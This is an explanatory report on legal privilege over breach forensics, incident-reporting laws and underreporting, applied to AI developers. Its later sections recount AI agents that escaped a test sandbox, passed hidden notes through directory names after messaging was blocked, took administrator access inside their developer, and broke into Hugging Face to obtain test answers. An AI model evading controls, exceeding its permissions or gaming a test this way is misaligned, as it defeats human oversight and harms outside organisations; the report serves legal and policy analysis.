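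If an engineer writes "they got everything" in a message, the customers' lawyers can show it to jurors even if she was wrong. The company cannot protect the logs by sending them to its own lawyers. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. An engineer therefore has to say what she saw in the logs, even though she can refuse to say what she told the lawyers.

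The customers can ask the company for its copy of the March 3 email, so they don't need the FBI's cooperation to read it. Privilege would not normally cover the message, because the FBI is not the company's lawyer.

A company must also preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the company. Claiming privilege from an early date is therefore risky. A company that says it was preparing for lawsuits on March 4 will find it hard to explain why it let its access logs be deleted automatically on April 1.

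### Attorney-client privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege, one of two rules that keep documents out of discovery, covers confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to get or give legal advice. An opponent cannot overcome it by showing a need for the document. The privilege can extend to a consultant who helps the lawyer understand the client's information, such as an accountant who explains a set of books, but judges apply this extension narrowly.

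Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It can cover a consultant's report that contains no legal advice, but it is weaker than attorney-client privilege. An opponent can sometimes obtain a protected document if they have a substantial need for the facts in it and no other reasonable way to get them, although a lawyer's opinions usually stay protected.

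A forensic report is hard to classify because a company's engineers need it to learn how the intruder got in and prevent a repeat, while its lawyers need the same information to defend the company in court. Federal judges generally ask whether the company would have obtained substantially the same report if no lawsuit had been likely, and the company has to prove that it would not have.

### Forensic reports that courts ordered companies to hand over

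Capital One, a US bank, found in July 2019 that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States. It already had a contract with the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate any breach. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later all three signed a letter under which Mandiant would do the same work on the same payment terms, but under the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

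In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One in June 2020 to hand over Mandiant's report on the breach. He accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits when Mandiant started work, but the bank could not show that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of lawsuits. Capital One first paid Mandiant from a retainer it had classed as "business critical", then from its cybersecurity budget. It later relabeled the payments from that budget as legal expenses. The report also went to about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant. Trenga took this as evidence that the bank needed the report for its business. Capital One settled the customers' case for $190 million in 2022, though the report was only part of the evidence against it.

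Hackers broke into the network of the law firm Clark Hill in September 2017 and published confidential information about a client, the Chinese businessman Guo Wengui, who sued the firm. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations. Its usual security supplier, eSentire, had worked on restoring the network, while the consultants Duff & Phelps had worked only for the firm's outside lawyers. On that basis, Clark Hill handed over eSentire's documents and withheld the Duff & Phelps report. The retailer Target had won with a similar argument in 2015.

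In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC*, Judge James Boasberg (2021) found little evidence of a second investigation. eSentire had produced no findings about the cause of the attack, and its work seemed to stop just as Duff & Phelps arrived, two days after the attack began. Clark Hill had also weakened its own case by refusing to tell Guo why the attack had happened. The firm said that everything it understood came from its outside lawyers and their consultants, which, if true, meant that eSentire had not worked out the cause.

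Boasberg also rejected Clark Hill's claim of attorney-client privilege, concluding that the firm had wanted the consultants' cybersecurity expertise more than its lawyers' advice. The report contained pages of recommendations for improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. He ordered the firm to hand over the report and to answer Guo's questions about the attack.

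Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania, lost a similar dispute in July 2021. After two security alerts in May 2019, it hired a law firm, which hired Kroll to investigate. The stated purpose of Kroll's contract was to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. A federal magistrate judge reasoned that Rutter's could hardly have been preparing for lawsuits over a breach when it did not yet know it had suffered one. The company's representative had also testified that he had not expected lawsuits at the time of the investigation. The judge found that attorney-client privilege did not apply either, because Kroll was collecting facts rather than helping to give legal advice.

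An AI developer's engineers may see an unfamiliar login to the storage system that holds its model weights and need several weeks to find out whether anyone copied them. Under the reasoning in the Rutter's case, a report on that investigation would have little protection from discovery, though it would contain what the FBI most wants to know.

Experian, the credit bureau, kept its report out of discovery in 2017. Its outside lawyers hired Mandiant and did not give the full report to the employees responding to the breach. The judge thought Experian would have shown those employees the full report if it had mainly wanted to repair its network. All these decisions come from federal trial courts and don't bind other judges, but a cautious lawyer can see which facts helped Experian and hurt Capital One.

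### How lawyers change an investigation

Lawyers run many breach investigations from the start. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites an industry guide's count of more than 4,000 incidents in 2018 in which lawyers coordinated the response. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

Insurers helped to put lawyers in charge of breach investigations. The first breaches that companies had to disclose mostly involved personal data, and legal fees and settlements were among the largest costs, so insurers brought in lawyers early. The practice then spread to ransomware attacks, although these lead to fewer lawsuits. Lawyers would probably be brought in early after a theft of model weights too, even though few users would have grounds to sue.

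Schwarcz and colleagues conducted more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. They found that lawyers increasingly tell forensic firms not to write a final report. Investigators may instead brief the lawyers by phone or video call, which leaves much less for an opponent to request. Several other practices they found match facts that counted against companies in court.

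| Fact that hurt a company in court | What the study found lawyers doing | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clark Hill's report recommended security improvements | Telling investigators to leave out recommendations | Engineers may leave the same weakness in place |
| Capital One used a forensic firm it already had under contract | Hiring a firm that barely knows the client's network | The investigation starts more slowly |
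| About 50 Capital One employees received the report | Limiting which employees learn the findings | The people repairing the network may not know how the intruder got in |
| Clark Hill gave its report to the FBI | Refusing to give written findings to law enforcement, regulators or insurers | Outsiders learn less about the attack |

Capital One had predicted some of this when it told Judge Trenga that ordering it to hand over the report would push companies to drop their regular forensic firms or hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. He replied that companies could protect their documents in other ways, such as by using different vendors, different contracts or separate teams. But a company that hires a different vendor during a breach may well end up with an unfamiliar one.

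Lawyers can also slow an investigation when investigators and engineers have to communicate through them. One forensic investigator told the researchers he once had to work with a company's lawyer who specialized in real estate and knew nothing about payment card security standards. A large AI developer would hire better-qualified lawyers, but even they might struggle to relay a detailed question about how its training systems store weights.

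The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but they cannot show how often lawyers use them or how much damage the practices do. Forensic investigators may also resent taking orders from lawyers. In an earlier essay on the same question, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (2022), the researchers acknowledged that it was not entirely clear how much privilege changes an investigation.

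Removing privilege might make matters worse, because employees who expect opponents to read what they write have less reason to be candid. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping breach-response documents confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved. In exchange, breached companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Companies could then write down what happened without first asking a lawyer, while plaintiffs and regulators would still get the facts they need to hold companies responsible.

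### Whether telling the government waives privilege

A company can lose privilege by showing a protected document to an outsider. If it gives its forensic report to the FBI, customers who later sue can argue that they are entitled to read it too. Guo made this argument against Clark Hill. Boasberg did not need to rule on it, because he had already found that the report was not privileged.

The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven Midwestern and nearby states, is the only federal appeals court to have clearly accepted selective waiver, which lets a company give a document to the government and keep it privileged against everyone else. In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), a company gave the SEC a law firm's report on possible bribery. The court let the company withhold the report from a private plaintiff, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate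 their own misconduct.

Most other federal appeals courts have rejected selective waiver. They argue mainly that privilege exists so that clients will speak openly to their lawyers, and a client who is willing to show a document to the government does not need that encouragement. They also think it unfair to let a company choose which of its opponents may read a document. The Sixth Circuit applied this reasoning in 2002 even though the Justice Department had signed a confidentiality agreement. The Second Circuit, however, declined in 1993 to rule out protection for companies that have such an agreement.

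The most relevant decision for AI developers based in California is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), because the person who lost privilege was the victim of a theft. A lawyer represented the heirs of Superman's creators in a dispute with DC Comics. A former associate at his firm took confidential documents and sent them to DC Comics. The lawyer asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them copies under a subpoena he had requested. The prosecutors promised not to pass the documents to anyone outside government unless the law or a court required it. The Ninth Circuit held that the lawyer had waived attorney-client privilege by voluntarily giving the documents to prosecutors, so DC Comics could use them in the dispute.

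Work-product protection is harder to lose. In the Ninth Circuit, it survives unless the company gives the document to an opponent or makes it substantially easier for an opponent to get. The FBI is not normally an opponent of a company that an outsider has hacked, so a report prepared for litigation might stay protected after the company shares it with the FBI. The argument is weaker for a report shared with the SEC or a state attorney general, because either could sue the company. It would also be weaker if a developer's own agents had attacked someone else, since the FBI might then be investigating the developer.

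State courts have their own rules. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court let shareholders obtain a law firm's report that McKesson had given to the SEC and federal prosecutors. McKesson lost attorney-client privilege and work-product protection for the report even though it had confidentiality agreements with both.

A developer in California can still report a breach without giving up privilege. Facts are not privileged, so its engineers can give the FBI the intruder's internet addresses, copies of the malicious software and a list of the files that left the network. The developer can keep its lawyers' analysis and the forensic report to itself. Reading a protected document aloud carries the same risk as handing it over. In 2017, a federal magistrate judge in Florida held that lawyers had waived work-product protection when they gave the SEC oral summaries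 of their notes on witness interviews.

Privilege law therefore gives companies more reason to withhold documents than to stay silent, but in practice it can be hard to report a breach while withholding documents. If the lawyers have told investigators not to write anything down, the company may have no plain list of facts to send. An engineer who calls the FBI without a lawyer could also reveal legal advice by accident. A lawyer who wants to avoid both problems may delay the call for days.

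Congress or the federal rule-makers could settle the disagreement between the appeals courts. The rule-makers considered allowing selective waiver in Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which took effect in 2008, but left it out. Under the rule, a company that gives a privileged report to a federal agency usually keeps privilege over its other documents on the subject, unless it uses the report to give a misleading picture.

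A company that cooperates with the FBI after a breach can still face demands from a regulator. In 2020, hackers linked to China broke into the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with the FBI on its response. The SEC later demanded the names of nearly 300 clients whose files the hackers might have seen, to look for insider trading and for breaches that clients had failed to disclose. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) call this a marked departure from how the federal government had treated cybercrime victims. In 2023, a judge ordered Covington to give up only seven names. An AI developer's customers might still worry that sharing secrets with it could draw a regulator's attention to them.

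### California's suit against OpenAI

State investigators began asking OpenAI for documents soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On August 4, several state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve everything related to the attack. The same month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

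California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own policies. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community, because the company's agents could attack any computer connected to the internet.

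The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while training and testing them, and because the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state cites this as evidence of poor monitoring. It also lists other targets, including databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases that held health information. In one incident, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

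According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint's figure counts losses of control, though Bonta's wording could suggest 80 attacks on other organizations. The count might include an agent that got past a limit inside a test environment but never reached anyone else's computer.

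The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas. Bonta says the company obstructed his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI's response included public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The dispute may go to court separately, because California's attorney general can ask a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena. OpenAI could withhold privileged documents from the state, as it could from a private opponent. If it handed them over voluntarily, it might have to give them to private plaintiffs too.

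OpenAI disputes the accusation of secrecy. In a statement to CNBC, it said it had published a detailed technical report on its models' behavior, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. The company complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

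Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and return money that people lost because of them, and to make each defendant pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. But courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, for about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than either sum.

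No court seems to have ruled on the claims yet. OpenAI's formal answer is probably not due until mid-December or later, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. Bonta defended the lawsuit in his newsletter on November 22, accusing OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

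Executives at other AI companies could take the case as a warning against telling regulators anything. OpenAI told the Attorney General how often it had lost control of its agents, and he put the number in a public complaint. Private plaintiffs can now cite that number without waiting for discovery. One private plaintiff, a public-interest law nonprofit, had sued OpenAI over the attack before California did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

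But OpenAI gave Bonta the number after he had opened an investigation into an attack that was already public, so the case is weak evidence about what happens to a company that comes forward before then. Bonta might well have sued without the number, since most of the complaint's opening pages concern the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's promises about safety. The incidents were also losses of control, so the case is weaker evidence about what would happen to a developer whose weights an outsider has stolen, although a state could still accuse that developer of misleading customers about its security.

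The state's complaint about the subpoenas suggests that withholding detail also carries legal risk. Bonta criticizes OpenAI for giving him too little, and he has made that criticism part of a public case about whether anyone can trust the company's statements on safety. OpenAI's lawyers had to advise the company without knowing whether a fuller account in August would satisfy him or give him 80 detailed examples to use in court.

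## When the law requires a report, and what a report sets off

OpenAI gave California's attorney general its count of incidents only after he opened an investigation. Legislators have tried to get such information to governments sooner by requiring companies to report certain events without being asked. All 50 US states have breach-notification laws, which cover thefts of personal data. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on serious incidents involving frontier AI models.

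### Personal data under California's notification law

California passed the first state breach-notification law in 2002. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the law applies to any business that operates in the state and owns or licenses computerized personal information. The business must notify California residents if it knows or reasonably believes that an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal information. Encrypted data counts only if the intruder probably also has a key to read it.

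"Personal information" has a narrow meaning here, usually a person's name together with an item from a fixed list. The list includes Social Security numbers, medical information, biometric data, and card numbers with any code needed to use them. A username or email address also counts if the intruder has the account's password.

| What the intruder copies from an AI developer | Must it notify Californians? |
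|---|---|
| Model weights | No |
| Research notes with no listed personal data | No |
| Users' email addresses, without passwords | No |
| Users' email addresses and working passwords | Yes |
| Employees' names and Social Security numbers | Yes |
| Chats in which named users describe their illnesses | Probably |

The last row depends on how a court reads "medical information", which the law defines to include information about a person's mental or physical condition. Even a very private chat about a divorce would not count.

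A developer also holds data that belongs to its business customers. If an intruder takes patient records that a hospital has uploaded, the statute requires the developer to tell the hospital "immediately" after discovering the breach, and the hospital must notify its patients. For this kind of data, the statute is stricter than Anthropic's standard contract, which allows 48 hours.

Until this year, California law required companies to notify residents "without unreasonable delay" but set no deadline in days. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 446* (2025), found that the Attorney General had received more than 240 notices of large breaches in roughly the first half of 2025. Companies sent many of them over a year after an intruder first reached the data. Some of those companies may have reported late because they were slow to detect the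 intruder.

Since January 1, 2026, businesses have had 30 calendar days from discovering a breach to notify affected California residents, according to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*. If more than 500 Californians must receive a notice, the business must also send a sample copy to the Attorney General within 15 days of notifying them. A developer that discovers a theft of passwords on March 1, 2027 would have until March 31 to tell its users. If it notified them on March 31, the Attorney General's copy would be due by April 15.

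The business can take longer if it needs time to determine the scope of the breach and secure its systems. It can also wait if a law enforcement agency decides that notice would impede a criminal investigation, which gives the business a reason to call the FBI early. Its eventual notice must mention any delay due to a law enforcement investigation, if known, so users would learn of the investigation.

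California posts the sample breach notices it receives on the Attorney General's public page, *Search Data Security Breaches*, where journalists, customers and class-action lawyers can read them.

### What one million Californians could claim

*Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) puts the fixed damages that Californians can claim after some thefts of personal data at $107 to $799 per consumer per incident. A consumer whose actual losses are higher can claim those instead. For a theft affecting one million Californians, the fixed damages come to between $107 million and $799 million. The state adjusts the rates for inflation every other January, next on January 1, 2027.

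Receiving a breach notice does not entitle anyone to this money. Under *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.150*, the plaintiffs must prove several things:

- The data was of a type the law covers, and the company had neither encrypted nor redacted it.
- Someone gained unauthorized access to the data, and it was then stolen or disclosed.
- The company failed to maintain reasonable security for that type of data.
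- That failure led to the theft or disclosure.

The main dispute is likely to be whether the company's security was reasonable. The company might have had good defenses if the intruder used a flaw that nobody knew about, but probably not if the intruder used a former employee's still-active password. Plaintiffs therefore want the forensic report on how the intruder got in, and companies' lawyers try to keep it out of discovery.

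Actual settlements can be much smaller than the statutory range suggests. Capital One's $190 million settlement came to about $1.90 for each person affected in the United States. At that rate, a settlement covering one million people would total $1.9 million. The Capital One breach happened in 2019, before Californians could claim these fixed damages, so a California class could probably negotiate more today. Even so, $799 million is closer to the worst case than to the likely outcome.

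These damages punish poor security rather than late notice, so a company with weak security can't escape them by notifying its users promptly. The notice also tells those users that they may have a claim, which they may never find out if the company breaks the law by staying silent. The damages therefore create an incentive to stay silent that the 30-day deadline has to overcome.

### Stolen weights under the frontier AI laws

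California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws cover developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They require these developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define that term in essentially the same words.

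The first part of the definition covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Exfiltration means copying data out of the company's systems, so it includes stealing the weights. If a foreign government steals a developer's best model and quietly uses it for research, none of the three laws requires the developer to report the theft.

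The definition also covers three other kinds of incident:

- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The underlying risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit does not count.

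Stolen weights could easily be worth more than $1 billion, and California and New York both count intangible property toward their $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. But the model itself must also do something, such as carry out a cyberattack without human oversight or evade its developer's control. A human hacker copying the weights does not meet that condition, though a model that broke into a rival developer and stole its weights might.

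The injury requirement also makes the duty hard to apply. If someone used a stolen model to help make a weapon that killed people a year later, the theft would have resulted in death, but the developer might never learn that its model was involved. All three laws set a 24-hour deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this deadline doesn't cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because such a theft isn't a critical safety incident.

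The laws differ more in their deadlines and recipients. The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, a version printed before final passage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or having facts for a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after having facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
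| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out the large gap between California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one. New York and Illinois also make it harder to delay a report by putting off a conclusion, because the deadline can start running once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. The SEC's four-day deadline, by contrast, starts only when a company decides that an incident is material.

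These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they are small for companies of that size. In the first invented example, the company saved $80 million by staying silent. With a 20% chance of discovery, adding $1 million to the penalty for concealment would raise the expected cost of silence by only $200,000.

A developer whose weights are stolen could still have violated SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. If a thief succeeded because a developer had ignored its own framework, the state could seek a penalty even though the developer had no duty to report the theft. That gives the developer a reason to keep the theft quiet. But if its framework promised to report such thefts, keeping quiet would also be a violation.

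SB 53's employee protections use a broader definition, in which a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects when they raise concerns, but it does not add to what the company must report.

California may send the reports it receives to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office must consider sending them to the state attorney general, and Illinois developers must report directly to the state attorney general. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests, but California's SB 53 has no clause that stops the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it.

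Only the attorneys general can seek the penalties. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, but California does not, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A private plaintiff in California might therefore try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but would have to show a loss of money or property.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's loss of control in July 2026 shows how hard these definitions are to apply. The timeline below is based on *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on a talk by two OpenAI employees at the Black Hat security conference.

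| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 7 | The origins of the attack go back to OpenAI's internal testing of an unreleased model. Its agents, given tasks that should have been impossible in the test environment, begin leaving one another notes. |
| July 4 | OpenAI has an internal security incident, after which it stops the agents from posting messages. |
| After July 4 | The agents create directories and use the directory names as messages. |
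| July 9 | The agents enter Hugging Face's servers. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent. |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible. |

The agents had first broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure but apparently did not find what they needed there. Hugging Face's notice of Thursday, July 16, said the incident had happened "earlier this week", which does not match the July 9 date, a full week before the notice. The agents may have got in on July 9 and done most of the damage several days later.

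*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

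Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the known financial damage was limited, so Arnold and Llerena rule out every part of the definition except deception. They then consider what the deception clause requires:

- The models must have deceived OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
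- The deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, but as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not planned for an attack on a real company. They think this condition is arguably met.
- The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack was a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

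The Black Hat account, which came after their article, strengthens the case for a report. Agents that hide messages in directory names after losing permission to post are getting around a control, and may be doing so deceptively. Catastrophic risk is also a reasonable argument for a report, because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's models did both. A company could still reply that the law requires evidence of an increased risk of harm on a huge scale, and a court might agree.

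Only California's law was in force at the time. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI learned the relevant facts from Hugging Face's notice on July 16, it had until July 31 to report. If the internal incident on July 4 had already revealed enough, the deadline was July 19. Outsiders cannot request an incident report under California's public-records law, so they might not know whether OpenAI filed one.

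California might have learned very little even from a required report. SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. OpenAI had already named GPT-5.6 Sol and described an unreleased model in its public statement of July 21. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reports that the company had not explained how the models worked together or how its own controls might have failed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the attack.

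SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state could have learned of the Hugging Face attack this way if an assessment had covered it. But the law does not specify how detailed a summary must be, and a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize.

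### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Under Article 55, developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to health, as in the United States, but also serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

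The act's definition does not mention stolen weights, but a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 covers them. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send an initial report within five days if their model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. Such a breach can include a theft of weights or a cyberattack by the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

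For OpenAI, the five-day reporting period would have started when it learned that its models were involved in the Hugging Face attack. If that was July 16, the report would have been due by July 21, the day OpenAI told the public. OpenAI might argue that EU law did not cover a test of an unreleased model, but that argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

The potential fines are also much larger than California's $1 million per violation. Under the act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained this power only in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, so there is little evidence of how it will use it.

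A report to the EU might also reach the US government. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements. They see this as a benefit for American security, but a developer that fears American regulators might see it as another reason not to report.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately requires a company to notify a data regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Italy's regulator, the Garante, accused OpenAI of failing to do this in 2023.

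On March 20, 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The GDPR covers accidental disclosures like this one, as well as break-ins. This incident was separate from the theft of research discussions earlier that year.

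OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, contacted affected subscribers and published an explanation on March 24, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, said OpenAI had not notified it of the breach. California's law would probably not have required notice, since the bug did not expose full card numbers or passwords.

At the end of March, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. The regulator's order mentioned the breach, but most of its concerns were about other issues, including the use of personal data to train the models and the lack of age checks. Spain's regulator opened its own inquiry in April, and the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

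In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had failed to report the breach, had trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not told people enough about how it used their data, and had no proper system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

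OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, then annulled it in March 2026. Early news reports of the annulment did not give the court's reasons, so they do not show whether it thought OpenAI had met its duty to notify. OpenAI avoided the fine, but only after a month offline and three years of legal work. Reporting to the Garante within 72 hours might have avoided one of the accusations, but it would not have prevented the others, and it might have brought the Garante's questions sooner.

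### How one duty to report can expose a larger breach

An intruder could copy a private US developer's model weights, training methods and plans for future models without taking any personal data or hurting anyone. State law would not normally require the developer to report this. Its contracts might, and so might CIRCIA, the federal incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure. If neither did, the developer could choose whether to tell the government.

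If the same intruder also takes the email addresses and working passwords of 600 Californians, the developer must notify them within 30 days, and the Attorney General receives and publishes a copy of the notice. At current rates, their fixed damages would total between $64,200 and $479,400, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. But the notice must describe in general terms what happened, and readers may ask what else the intruder took, which could bring to light a theft worth billions of dollars.

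The Attorney General also enforces SB 53, so after reading the notice he could ask whether the developer had protected its weights as it had promised in its published framework. If any affected users were in Europe, the developer might have to report to a data regulator there within 72 hours. A listed developer would also have to consider whether the theft was material to investors, and all its answers would have to be consistent. Its lawyers might look closely at whether the stolen passwords worked, because if they didn't, the developer might not have to notify anyone.

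Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They want lawmakers to require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. A company could send a brief notice first and the details later, and for some events it could submit anonymous, combined reports. That would reduce the risk of volunteering information. But so few companies train frontier models that officials could probably guess who sent an anonymous report.

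## Evidence that firms underreport breaches

Companies that hide breaches are hard to count, because a hidden breach enters the data only if someone else reveals it or the company admits it in confidence, for example to a government statistician. Outsiders are more likely to notice stolen card numbers, which turn up for sale, than copied research, which may not. Surveys miss companies that never noticed the intruder and those that don't want to disclose a breach.

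The gap between the number of attacks companies disclose and the total number of breaches is weak evidence of underreporting. Listed US companies disclosed about 300 cyberattacks between 2010 and 2015, while Verizon's investigators put the number of data breaches in the whole US private sector at more than 20,000. Amir, Levi and Livne, in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), consider the first number suspiciously low. But many of the 20,000 breaches were probably at privately held companies, which have no public shareholders to tell, and many may have been too small to matter to investors.

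The evidence also covers two kinds of underreporting. Studies of share prices examine whether companies told investors, while official surveys ask companies whether they told the police or other outsiders. A company can tell the government before it tells investors. The retailer Target met federal investigators on December 13, 2013 about a theft of customers' card numbers, but told the public only on December 19, the day after the journalist Brian Krebs broke the story.

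### Attacks that outsiders exposed

Amir, Levi and Livne studied 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They combined a commercial database of cyberattacks with one to which Verizon and about 70 other organizations contribute, then checked the dates against news stories and company filings. They sorted the attacks into three groups:

- In 143 cases, the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
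- In 47 cases, the company had known about the attack for at least two days without announcing it when an outsider revealed it. The researchers call these attacks withheld.
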